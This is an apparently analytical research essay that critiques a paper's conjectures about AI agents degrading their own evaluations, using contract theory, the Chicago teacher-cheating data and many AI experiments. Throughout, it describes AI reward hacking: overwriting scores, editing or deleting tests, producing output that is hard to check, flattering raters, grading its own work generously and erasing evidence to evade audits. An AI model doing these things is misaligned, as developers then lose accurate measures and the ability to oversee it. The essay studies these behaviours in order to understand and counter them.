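Wang and Huang conflate tampering with obscuring. In section 5.5 of their paper, after listing the conditions under which their framework does not apply, they mention an agent that can modify its own evaluation system, which would be tampering. They call this case an extension rather than a failure and refer the reader to the conjectures in section 6. But in section 6.1 they define the Campbell regime as one in which the agent degrades the evaluation "not by modifying the evaluator's code" but by producing outputs that are harder to assess, which is obscuring.

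The rest of section 6 mostly follows the narrower definition. Its basic assumption, C1, is that effective coverage never rises as the agent's capability budget grows, which could be true even if the agent did nothing to cause it. A stronger version lets the agent spend m units on reducing coverage from K₀ to K₀ − h(m). This formula can represent a deleted test. When an agent overwrites its accuracy with 1.0, the formula can represent the lost coverage but not the higher score the agent gains.

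An experiment in which a model edits its tests would therefore not show that the Campbell regime exists as Wang and Huang define it. To show that, researchers would need to find an agent that gives up some useful work to make its output harder to judge. Campbell's own example from Texarkana doesn't fit the definition well either, because teaching pupils the answers is closer to input tampering.

### Hard cases

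Flattering a rater could be almost any of the five acts, depending on its effect. If raters give pleasant answers higher marks, their taste is part of the rule and flattery is gaming. If flattery makes them check less carefully, it is obscuring. It is rule tampering if it changes the standards they apply to later answers, and feedback tampering if a reward model then learns from their ratings.

The evidence is strongest for gaming. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more, which might lead people to check less, although trust is not a measure of checking. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model different instructions to create four personas. Under pressure from a simulated user, the persona told to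 put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, and the most flattering one 8.7%. Yet the accurate persona received the lowest ratings from its users for respect and satisfaction. The persona had no significant effect on how often people changed their opinions. This is only weak evidence against rule tampering, because the opinions were about topics such as the four-day week, not about what makes a good answer.

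*AI Sycophancy and Decisions (2026)* reports an experiment in which a measurably sycophantic model still made people's choices more accurate where there was a right answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions (2024)* proposes testing whether a system has changed someone's standards by comparing how their preferences develop with how they would have developed without it. Any difference counts as influence. Persuading a rater to value good sources is therefore influence just as flattery is, and someone must still judge which influences the principal would accept.

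Suppose an agent answers a research question after a chain of 300 tool calls that no reviewer can follow. The evaluation has become less accurate whether or not the agent chose those steps because they were hard to follow, and assumption C1 requires only this loss of accuracy. To find out whether the agent favours confusing work, a developer could offer it a short method and a long one of equal quality, and see whether it picks the long one more often when a reviewer's score is at stake. Length alone is little evidence that work is hard to check, since a formal proof may be longer than an informal one and much harder to read, but a computer can check every line of it.

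When a model grades itself, the agent and the scoring system overlap. Africa and Ting trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one arrangement the grade was the reward, and in the other an outside measure set the reward and the grade had no effect. On summarisation, where both grades and accuracy ran from 0 to 1, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the first arrangement and 0.55 in the second. Accuracy was measured by overlap with a reference summary, and even good summaries may score low on this measure, so the 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence. But both arrangements used the same measure, so the 0.37 difference between them is better evidence that control of the reward made a difference.

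This is input tampering, even though the developer gave the model every power it used. The rule that the reward equals the reported grade never changed, but the grade was the evidence of quality, and it stopped varying with quality as the developer intended. Grading can also be unreliable without tampering. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce models' bias towards their own work.

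### Authorisation, intent and accuracy

Suppose a coding agent finds that a test rejects correct answers, and fixes it without asking. The score is now more accurate. Similarly, the rule in the rocks-and-diamonds game starts out wrong, and the agent could correct it by stepping on the right squares. This would still be tampering under the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, because the designer assumed that the agent would not touch those squares. It is reasonable to count even good repairs as tampering, since the principal can't tell them from self-serving ones without checking. If the agent reports the faulty test instead, the principal gets the same benefit and still decides what to change.

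The opposite case is a change that the principal requested. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it. The work was authorised, so it was not tampering. Anthropic still warned that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it, and that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It judged the risk with Opus 4.6 to be small, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals. That finding offers some reassurance, but less than if the model had played no part in the evaluations.

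*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself? (2026)* distinguishes systems that revise their own standard of evaluation from systems whose designers revise it for them. Anthropic's case formally belongs to the second group, but in practice it moves towards self-revision whenever an engineer approves a change without understanding it.

Intent is a poor criterion for tampering because it is hard to observe and can differ from the result. In another of the games that Çağatan and Zhao used, the agent might cross a square that shuts it down, and the hidden score rewards it for not avoiding the interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but only because it mistook the square for an object to collect. Intent still helps predict what an agent will do next, because one that tampers on purpose will probably look for another way once the developer blocks the first.

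Authorisation is the better test of whether an act is tampering, but it cannot replace accuracy, which is the better test of whether the act damages the measure. Wang, Zhang and Shao list the two separately among seven obligations that an edit to a harness can violate. They judge each edit by comparing the code before and after it, without considering intent or benefit. When they asked Claude Opus 5 to examine edits that another model had planted, it distinguished tampering from matched harmless edits 90.4% of the time but named the correct obligation only 49.5% of the time. Some of those errors may occur because the obligations overlap, since a single edit can both exceed its permission and spoil a measurement.

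Permission also rarely covers every case. Everitt and colleagues allow the designer's conditions to be implicit, and in practice many will be, just as a contract to carry boxes doesn't mention the vase. A developer who asks an agent to repair an unreliable test has probably permitted changes to that test but not to others. If the agent decides that the test is beyond repair and deletes it, it's unclear from the request whether it had permission.

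## What contract theory says about measures the agent can alter

Wang and Huang offer only conjectures about agents that change their evaluation, but economists have been proving theorems about one version of the problem since the 1980s. In the economists' models, a worker can falsify the evidence of performance at some personal cost. The payment rule stays the same but is applied to a false figure, so in the terms used above, the worker tampers with an input.

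Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, studied two people who share the risk of one person's uncertain income. That person dislikes risk and can falsify the income figure at a cost. Under the best contract that leaves no reason to falsify, the payment between them is the same for all low incomes. At higher incomes it changes with income, but by less than a dollar for each dollar. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract overall may involve some falsification, though none at the highest incomes.

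### A bonus that also pays for false results

The earlier example of a teacher's bonus shows why a principal might tolerate falsification. A unit of drill added 3 to the score and 1 to learning, while a unit of explanation added 1 to the score and 3 to learning. The best bonus was 0.6 per point.

Suppose the teacher can also correct pupils' answers after the test. Each unit of correcting adds 3 to the score and nothing to learning, and, as with the other activities, the cost to the teacher is half the square of the amount done. At a bonus of b per point, the teacher now does 3b units of drill, b of explanation and 3b of correcting. The net gain is 6b − 9.5b², which is highest when b is about 0.32. The possibility of cheating cuts the best bonus almost in half and reduces the net gain from 1.8 to 0.95.

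Even at this lower rate, nearly half of the points the bonus produces are false. Abolishing the bonus would eliminate them, but the school would also lose the extra teaching. The school does better by making cheating harder. If correcting answers were ten times as hard for the teacher, the best bonus would rise to 0.55 and the net gain to 1.65.

The arithmetic would be the same for an honest activity that raised scores and taught nothing, such as practising how to guess on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Huang's model leaves out both activities.

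### A manager who reports the profit

Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, work out the best contract for a manager who can misstate a firm's profit. The owner first sets the contract. The manager then chooses how hard to work, sees the actual profit, x, and reports a figure, R, to the owner, who can't check it before paying. The manager's payoff is

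salary + bonus(R) + share × x − g(R − x) − h(effort)

The share is the part of the firm the manager owns, and h is the cost of effort. The cost of overstating profit, g, includes the work of inventing and hiding the false figures as well as any penalties the manager expects. Crocker and Slemrod assume that a very small overstatement costs almost nothing and that each further dollar costs more than the last.

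The manager raises the report until one more dollar would add as much to the cost as to the bonus:

bonus′(R) = g′(R − x)

Any bonus that rises with reported profit leads the manager to overstate profit to some extent. A manager on a fixed salary would report honestly, but their only reason to work would be their share of the firm. Crocker and Slemrod conclude that no contract based on reported profit can motivate a manager both to maximise profit and to report it honestly.

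This conclusion depends on small overstatements costing the manager almost nothing. If the first dollar of overstatement cost the manager 40 cents, a bonus of up to 40 cents per reported dollar would produce no overstatement. The owner might still choose a larger bonus and accept some overstatement.

When g is half the square of the overstatement, the best contract leads the manager to overstate profit by

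R − x = v · p(x) / f(x)

Here p(x) is how much the probability of a profit above x rises when the manager works slightly harder, f(x) is the probability density of profit at x, and v is the value to the owner of a stronger incentive to work. A steeper bonus around x rewards the manager for getting profit past that level, which is more useful where effort makes a large difference. But it also encourages overstatement whenever profit is near x, which does more harm where such profits are common. At the highest possible profit, p is zero because no profit can exceed it, so the manager reports that profit honestly, as in Lacker and Weinberg's result.

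Crocker and Slemrod solve an example in which profit lies between 0 and 1. If the manager exerts effort z, the probability that profit is at most x is x to the power z, and the effort costs z³/3. The table gives the outcome for different ownership shares. Its two middle columns are calculated from their formulas. Total surplus is expected profit minus the costs of effort and overstatement.

| Manager's share of the firm | Effort | Expected profit | Average overstatement | Total surplus |
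|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.379 | 0.275 | 0.193 | 0.230 |
| 25% | 0.442 | 0.307 | 0.116 | 0.269 |
| 50% | 0.505 | 0.336 | 0.060 | 0.290 |
| 100% | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0 | 0.303 |

A manager with no share turns an actual profit of 0.37 into a report of 0.72. Higher profits always produce higher reports, so the owner can work out the actual profit from the report. The owner still agrees in advance to pay for inflated figures, because a contract that removed the inflation would also remove too much of the incentive to work. In this example, the surplus is 0.073 lower than under full ownership. Most of that loss comes from the reduced effort caused by weaker incentives, and only 0.026 comes from the cost of overstating.

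The owner would prefer to base pay on actual profit, but the model assumes that the contract can't wait until that is known. Crocker and Slemrod defend this assumption with the case of Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications company. Nortel paid selected officers more than $50 million in bonuses after reporting a profit for the first half of 2003, then restated its earnings downward in 2004. A dozen executives whom the company had not implicated agreed to return $8.6 million in cash, but Crocker and Slemrod found that companies rarely recovered such bonuses. The restatement was also expensive, occupying nearly half of Nortel's 1,500 finance employees.

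Ownership solves the problem in the table because the manager's share pays according to actual profit. In practice, this works only if the report doesn't distort the share price. Goldman and Slezak (2006), in *An equilibrium model of incentive contracts in the presence of information manipulation*, treat stock-based pay as a "double-edged sword" that encourages managers to work but also to spend the firm's resources on misrepresenting its performance. Crocker and Slemrod find that if investors took reports at face value, the best bonus would be flatter. Weaker incentives are a common result in this literature, but some models predict more performance pay in industries where manipulation is easier.

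### Altered tests in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They used pupils' answers to every question on a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics, given in grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000. The data covered more than 40,000 classes, counting each year's class separately.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as a long block of identical answers from many pupils, or a class that missed easy questions and got hard ones right. In most classes, the two signs were only weakly related. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, however, unusual swings in scores were far more common than this weak relationship would predict.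 Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating, which they estimate affected 3.4% to 5.6% of classes each year on at least one of four tests.

The true rate of cheating is probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating by correcting six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method detected it less than 60% of the time. It flagged simulated teachers who produced the same gain honestly only 2% of the time.

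The strongest evidence comes from a retest in spring 2002, which is also the subject of Jacob and Levitt's *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). The school district retested more than 100 classes a few weeks after the regular test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows how much reading scores had risen since the previous spring, as measured by each test. The district's average rise on the regular test was 14.3.

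| Type of class | Gain on regular test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Before the retest, Jacob and Levitt had sorted the classes by whether their answers looked suspicious. If the large gains had come from luck, they should have shrunk in both groups, but only the suspicious classes lost their gains.

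Cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996, the district put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils met national norms in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils with low scores. In classes one standard deviation below average, probation raised the rate of suspected cheating on each test by 0.43 percentage points and holding pupils back raised it by 0.65 points, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average, which were at little risk under either policy, showed no significant change.

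The difficulty of cheating also mattered, as the theory predicts. Classes that combined two grades were 65% less likely to come under suspicion, presumably because the teacher would have had to falsify two different tests. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to come under suspicion, but they taught third grade while other teachers swapped classes, so the grade may explain part of the difference.

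The evidence on managers is less clear. Crocker and Slemrod cite a study by Cheng and Warfield (2005) of accruals, the part of reported earnings that doesn't match cash received or paid in the period. Managers have much discretion over accruals. Firms that paid more in stock had larger abnormal accruals, and their reported earnings seemed less informative. But this is a correlation, and firms that pay in stock may differ in other ways. Studies of outright fraud have had mixed results. Dechow and colleagues (1996) found no link between earnings-based bonuses and enforcement actions by the US securities regulator. Johnson, Ryan and Tian (2003) found that executives at firms accused of fraud had more to gain from a higher share price than executives at similar firms.

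### Whether anyone has observed degradation in people

Wang and Huang describe the degradation of a contract by the agent as "theorized but never cleanly observed in human organizations". If degradation includes falsifying the evidence on which a contract depends, the test cheating in Chicago schools is a counterexample. The scores overstated what pupils knew, cheating became more common when more depended on the scores, and the excess disappeared when pupils were retested under secure conditions. Jacob and Levitt couldn't tell whether teachers had changed the answer sheets, given pupils the answers during the test or taught them the questions beforehand, but any of these would have made the scores a worse guide to learning.

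Wang and Huang have a better case under their own narrower definition, which covers only work that is harder to assess. Altered answer sheets don't fit it, because they are as easy to mark as unaltered ones. The finding that earnings were less informative at firms that paid in stock comes closer to fitting, but it doesn't show that managers gave up useful work to make their performance harder to judge.

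The Chicago evidence also doesn't show that agents start to degrade an evaluation once they are capable enough, because the 1996 reforms changed the consequences of low scores, not teachers' abilities. Jacob and Levitt didn't measure how much teaching was lost to cheating. The classes with suspicious answers but ordinary gains did badly on the retest. However, Jacob and Levitt had selected them as likely cases of poor teachers hiding poor results, so the teaching may have been just as poor without the cheating.

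### From managers to models

Because a manager can turn down a job, the owner must offer a salary that covers both the cost of effort and the expected cost of overstating profit. A model can't refuse to be trained, so the developer doesn't need to offer it such compensation. But the developer still pays for any computing time the model spends on tampering, and so bears some of the waste.

Managers also have limited wealth. In Crocker and Slemrod's model, this prevents the ideal contract, in which the manager buys the whole firm and so has no reason to falsify anything. An AI developer can set a reward or penalty of any size, but has no firm to sell to the model. An owner receives the actual profit even if no one measures it correctly, whereas some procedure has to compute a training reward, and the model may be able to interfere with that procedure.

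In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence of a violation survives concealment, the agent can't learn the audit in advance, and the developer can make the penalty large enough. If an agent can erase the evidence and loses less by doing so than it gains from the violation, no penalty and no frequency of audits will deter every type, because the probability of detection is zero once the evidence is gone.

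The cost of falsifying is the hardest part of the theory to apply to AI agents. For a manager, it includes time, trouble and the risk of prosecution. Gans and Holden point out that an AI agent may use the developer's resources to conceal things at no cost to itself, and that a nominal penalty may not change which action it prefers. As the cost of falsifying approaches zero, the weaker-incentives result implies that the best bonus for the teacher who can correct answers also falls towards zero.

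Crocker and Slemrod also assume that bigger lies cost more, which may not hold for AI agents. A program that overwrites its score can write the maximum as easily as a slightly higher number. If every tampered run reports the maximum, the developer can't infer the quality of the work from the score the way the owner in their model can.

Training often includes a penalty for straying from the starting model, which acts like a cost of falsifying. Its strength is β in the training formula given earlier. Suppose the starting model gives a poor answer worth 0 in 89.99% of runs, gives a good answer worth 0.5 in 10%, and tampers to obtain a score of 1 in 0.01%. With β at 0.1, training raises the share of good answers to 83% and the share of tampering to 12%. Doubling β halves the strength of the incentive. This cuts tampering to 0.7% but also cuts good answers to 57%, so the developer faces much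 the same trade-off as the firm's owner.

This protection depends on how rarely the starting model tampers. If it tampered in 1% of runs, all of which would otherwise have produced poor answers, training with the weaker incentive would raise tampering to 41%.

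## The conjecture of a capability threshold

Wang and Huang's first conjecture is that an agent spends its whole capability budget on work unless the budget exceeds a capability threshold, B*. Above B*, the agent spends some of the budget on degrading its evaluation.

The conjecture combines the two assumptions about coverage mentioned earlier. One is C1, that effective coverage never rises with the budget:

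∂K_eff/∂B ≤ 0

K_eff is the number of quality dimensions that the evaluation system can still judge accurately. The agent can spend m of its B units on degrading the evaluation, which leaves B − m for work and reduces the number of evaluated dimensions from K₀ to K(m) = K₀ − h(m).

Conjecture 1 states that there is a critical budget, B*, with these properties:

- Below B*, the agent's best choice is m = 0, and the results for a fixed evaluation fully describe its behaviour.
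- Above B*, the best m is positive, and coverage falls because of what the agent does.
- At B*, the marginal benefit of degrading the evaluation equals the marginal cost in lost production.

Wang and Huang support this by comparing the value of spending a unit of budget on work with the value of spending it on degradation. They assume that the first small amount of effort on any dimension is enormously productive, so when B is tiny, work is worth more than any finite benefit from degradation. As B grows, diminishing returns make further work less valuable, while the benefit of degradation supposedly grows in proportion to B^β and eventually exceeds the value of work. The difference between the two values therefore changes sign. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous quantity can't change sign without passing through zero, so the two values must be equal at some budget in between.

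The paper calls this a partial analysis and acknowledges not showing that the net benefit of degradation always rises with B. If the benefit doesn't always rise, there could be several crossings, but the conjecture needs exactly one. The paper also never defines β or derives the term B^β from the model. Returns can diminish without ever becoming small. A production function could meet all the paper's conditions even if each extra unit of effort always added at least 1 to quality. Work might then remain more worthwhile than degradation at every budget.

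### Whether coverage falls as agents improve

The argument for C1 is that more capable agents produce more complex output, such as longer chains of tool use. Wang and Huang again cite the data processing inequality, this time to conclude that an evaluation signal of fixed size loses accuracy as the work becomes more complex. The inequality doesn't imply this, because it doesn't compare one agent's work with another's. A more capable agent might produce work that is easier to judge, such as a program with a machine-checkable proof attached.

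C1 is therefore an empirical claim, and it describes an evaluator that stays the same. If E is the evaluator's ability, the change in coverage as AI develops is

dK_eff/dB = ∂K_eff/∂B + (∂K_eff/∂E) · (dE/dB)

C1 concerns only the first term on the right. The second term is positive if progress that improves agents also improves the systems that judge them, so the total could have either sign.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment on people's ability to judge AI output in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the raters approved many more of their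 wrong outputs.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on those written before it (558 seconds on average, against 540), so they weren't being lazy. The incorrect programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic.

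Even taken at face value, this is poor evidence for C1, because the trained models were barely better at the tasks. The experiment shows that training on a weak evaluation can make output harder to judge while capability stays about the same.

It also has problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the story. Under these conditions a model can't learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound correct. When Chandna and co-authors supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

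They retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human ratings. When they put the cuts back but kept their other changes, the newer model did little better than chance, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole difference. In the programming task, the original code truncated about a third of the problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The original experiment still illustrates obscuring well, but it isn't a reliable guide to how often ordinary training produces it.

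Later experiments test C1 more directly because they vary the capability of the model whose work is judged. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), each of 15 models judged answers from all 15 without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. This is the passive decline that C1 describes, because nobody had asked the stronger model to fool the judge. It made fewer obvious mistakes, such as contradicting itself, so its errors ran consistently through otherwise orderly reasoning.

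*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports a similar result. It compares deliberately flawed answers written by GPT-4o with ones that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to the same questions. All seven AI judges did worse on the newer model's answers, by 17.8 percentage points on average, although GPT-4o had rated the two sets about equally subtle. The comparison covers only two writing models, from different companies, so some of the gap could be due to style.

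Fewer errors can get through even when the detection rate is lower. Suppose a weak model is wrong 60% of the time and a strong one 15% of the time, and the judge catches their errors at the two rates that Zhou and colleagues found. About 19% of the weak model's answers would be undetected errors, compared with 12% of the strong model's. Whether coverage has fallen here depends on what K_eff is supposed to represent, and Wang and Huang don't say how to measure it.

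The evidence on improving evaluators is mixed. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, judges that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers. On hard mathematics problems, however, their accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that general ability helped the judge of a debate more than the debaters, but helped models that hid flaws in code more than models that looked for them.

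Developers can also update an evaluator during training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model's capability grows. While training a coding model, the team repeatedly used an AI reviewer to look for new shortcuts in the model's recent work, and added the recurring ones to a monitor that penalised them. Trained without the monitor, the model passed 28.57% of test tasks by using a shortcut that the monitor could recognise. Training with the monitor reduced this to 0.56% and raised the share of tasks passed without such a shortcut from 40.22% to 60.53%. But these figures count only the kinds of shortcut that the monitor covers, so any kind that the reviewer never noticed would count as honest work.

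C1 is thus plausible for a fixed evaluator, at least where the evaluator has to find errors by reading. It has much less support as a claim about AI progress, in which evaluators change too.

### Why the agent would never start

Even if C1 is true, Conjecture 1 is false in Wang and Huang's model. The agent maximises λ times its score plus (1 − λ) times the principal's benefit. An evaluated dimension adds λrᵢgᵢ(eᵢ) to this total through the score, and that amount is never negative. Removing the dimension from the evaluation subtracts that amount and adds nothing.

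Suppose the agent spends m units on reducing coverage and then divides the rest of its budget in the best way it can. The same division would be worth at least as much to the agent with the evaluation intact, because the score would include additional terms that are positive or zero. It would also still have the m units to spend on work, and in this model more work always helps. If Φ(B, K) is the most the agent can achieve with budget B and K evaluated dimensions, then for any positive m

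Φ(B − m, K₀ − h(m)) ≤ Φ(B − m, K₀) < Φ(B, K₀)

So m = 0 is the best choice at every budget, whatever the shape of h. C1 doesn't change this. If coverage falls by itself as agents improve, K₀ is lower for the more capable agent, but that agent still has no reason to reduce it further.

In the earlier coding example, the agent had 20 units and λ = 0.5, and its work was worth 10 to it. If it spent 1 unit on making correctness impossible to judge, its weight on correctness would fall from 1 to 0.5, and it could then achieve at most 6.2.

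In Wang and Huang's model, the agent's only constraint is its budget, and the evaluation is a source of reward. The agent gains nothing by making its work impossible to evaluate, because work that isn't evaluated earns no reward. Their description of the benefit of manipulation as coming from "relaxing the evaluation constraint" therefore doesn't fit their model.

Under other marking rules, an agent could gain from making its work illegible. For instance, the teacher might drop the unreadable question and let the others count for more. Suppose the principal values ten dimensions equally, and the score covers five of them with weights that always add up to 10. The agent can obscure only one of the five, using 2 units of its budget, which raises the score's weight on each of the other four from 2 to 2.5. With λ = 0.5 and the same production function as before, the agent gains from this whenever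 its budget is above 22. Coverage falls when the budget crosses that threshold, but the threshold depends on a marking rule that Wang and Huang don't assume.

### A benefit that produces a threshold

A simpler repair is to let each unit spent on the evaluation add τ to the reported score. Coverage stays the same, and the agent is now tampering, not obscuring. It maximises

λ · (honest score + τm) + (1 − λ) · (principal's benefit)

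In the coding example, with λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, each unit of tampering is worth λτ = 0.25 to the agent. Each unit of work is worth less than the one before. After b units of work, divided 80/20 as before, one more unit is worth √(1.25/b), where 1.25 is the sum of the squares of the two weights, 1 and 0.5. The two values are equal when b is 20, so B* = 20. The agent spends any units beyond that on tampering.

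| Budget | Effort on correctness | Effort on readability | Spent on tampering | Reported score | Score from honest work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 36 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16 | 4 | 80 | 48 | 17.9 |

At B = 36, the agent spends 16 units on the score, which is 16 instead of 10.7. Its real work is the same as at B = 20, so the principal gets nothing from those 16 units. A developer who saw only the scores would conclude that the agent's performance had doubled.

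The conjecture can be proved in this form, and for more than this one example. It is enough that the following conditions hold:

- What tampering adds to the score depends only on how much the agent spends on it. It is positive for some amount of spending and never exceeds a fixed rate per unit.
- The first units of work are enormously productive on every dimension, and the value of further units eventually falls towards zero.

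Because returns to work diminish, an agent with a large budget loses less by giving up a given amount of work than an agent with a small budget does. Both gain the same from tampering. So if tampering is worthwhile at one budget, it is worthwhile at every larger budget, and there can't be more than one threshold. An agent with a small enough budget is honest, because every unit of work is worth more to it than the highest return per unit it could get from tampering. Once the budget is large enough, the agent loses almost nothing by giving up a few units of work, so it tampers.

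The conjecture depends mainly on a property economists call single crossing, which means that as the budget grows, the net gain from tampering goes from negative to positive once and never goes back. Wang and Huang did not verify that this property holds. The proof cannot establish it without first stating the benefit of tampering.

The threshold also depends on the limit on the rate of tampering. If spending m units on the evaluation added 2√m to the score, the first units of tampering would be as productive as the first units of work. The agent in the coding example would then spend a sixth of its budget on tampering, however small the budget, so there would be no threshold. A developer who leaves an unprotected test file in the agent's workspace may create something close to this case, since the first edit takes very little effort and can raise the score a great deal.

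Wang and Huang advise developers who accept the conjecture to assess whether an agent's capability is approaching B*, and if so to concentrate on making the evaluation robust instead of broad. They don't explain how to estimate B*. In the repaired coding example, it is

B* = (1 + (1 − λ)²) / (λτ)²

When τ is 0.5, the threshold is about 5 if λ is 0.9, but 724 if λ is 0.1. A developer would therefore need a good estimate of λ, which is hard to get from an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

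### When a more capable agent has less need to cheat

Some forms of tampering replace the score instead of adding to it. Suppose the coding agent can use 4 units of effort to lock its score at 20, whatever the quality of its work. With a budget of 100 units, honest work is worth 22.4 to the agent. Tampering is worth 23.9, because the locked score contributes 10 (half of 20) and the other 96 units of effort contribute 13.9, so the agent tampers. With a budget of 200 units, honest work is worth 31.6 and tampering 29.8, so the agent works honestly.

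This agent is honest below a budget of 4, because it can't afford to tamper. It tampers from 4 up to about 141 and is honest again above that. The earlier proof doesn't apply because the gain from tampering now depends on the score that the agent would have earned otherwise, and that score rises with its budget. (The agent's honest score would already pass 20 at a budget of 125. It goes on tampering for a while after that because, with the score locked, it can divide its effort in the way that the principal's aims favour.)

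Fixed scores are common in practice. The highest possible result on a set of tests is a full pass, so an agent that can pass them all honestly gains nothing by overwriting the result, except perhaps the effort it saves. Obscuring can work the same way. If a reviewer approves any code in which she finds no fault, unreadable code gets the same approval as good code, and an agent gains most from writing unreadable code when its readable code would fail.

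Several experiments suggest that models cheat more when honest success is harder. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* that most models exploited planted loopholes more often when games were made harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), more models tended to attempt cheating on harder programming tasks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that, among the Anthropic reasoning models they tested on programming problems, those that solved more problems cheated less. They warn, however, that these models may still cheat on problems harder than the ones in their benchmark.

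These results also fit the version of Conjecture 1 with a threshold, so they aren't evidence against the conjecture. Suppose each unit of effort produces A times as much quality as before, so that a lower A represents a harder task. The threshold in the repaired example then becomes 20A². Making the task twice as hard, with A = 0.5, lowers the threshold from 20 to 5, and a previously honest agent with a budget of 10 units starts to tamper. Harder tasks therefore lead to more tampering whether tampering adds to the score or locks it. The predictions of the two versions differ only for an agent whose budget grows while everything else stays the same.

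The conjecture holds everything except B constant, but real progress rarely changes B alone. A new model may have more computing time, be better at the work and be better at finding loopholes, all at once. In the repaired example, doubling a model's skill at the work raises its threshold from 20 to 80, but doubling the yield of tampering as well returns it to 20. The conjecture alone therefore can't predict whether the next model will be above or below its own threshold. That also requires knowing how the resources tampering requires and the yield it produces change with capability.

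There is little evidence on this so far. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) includes an experiment that made a loophole harder to use. The prompt contained a hint that gave away the answer, and in the harder versions the model had to work the answer out from the hint, for example by calculating 3 × 3 + 3 instead of reading 12. With each additional step, the model took longer to learn to exploit the hint, but it still reached similar rewards in the end. This delay was in training time, though, which isn't the same as the budget an agent divides within a single task.

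A sudden change in behaviour wouldn't be enough to locate B* either, because it can also occur when agents only game a fixed reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports abrupt falls in true reward as such agents became more capable. Marklund and colleagues also proved their catastrophe result for a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to give the same model larger and larger budgets for the same task, provide a way of tampering that uses a known amount of budget and has a known yield, and record how much of each budget the model uses for tampering.

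## The conjecture that more capability can leave the principal worse off

Wang and Huang's second conjecture concerns what happens to the principal once the agent passes the capability threshold, B*. If the first conjecture holds and the agent's behaviour changes sharply enough at B*, the principal's benefit

- rises with the agent's budget, B, at every budget below B*
- may fall as B grows just above B*.

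They call the range in which the principal's benefit falls a capability trap, because making the agent more capable there gives the developer a worse result. The claim about budgets below B* follows from the fixed model, in which a bigger budget raises effort on every dimension. The claim that the benefit may fall above B* is weak as worded, because a single example would prove it and no number of counterexamples could refute it. It is more useful to ask what makes the benefit fall.

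### When tampering pays better as the agent improves

In the repaired coding example, each unit spent on tampering adds τ to the reported score. If τ stays at 0.5, the agent never does more than 20 units of work, so the principal's benefit stays at 12 above the threshold and there is no trap.

If τ instead grows with the budget B, as 0.5√(B/20), the threshold is still 20, but above it the agent does only 400/B units of work, because tampering becomes more productive as the budget grows.

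| Budget | Units of work | Reported score | Principal's benefit | Benefit if τ stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 40 | 10 | 26.9 | 8.5 | 12 |
| 80 | 5 | 79 | 6 | 12 |

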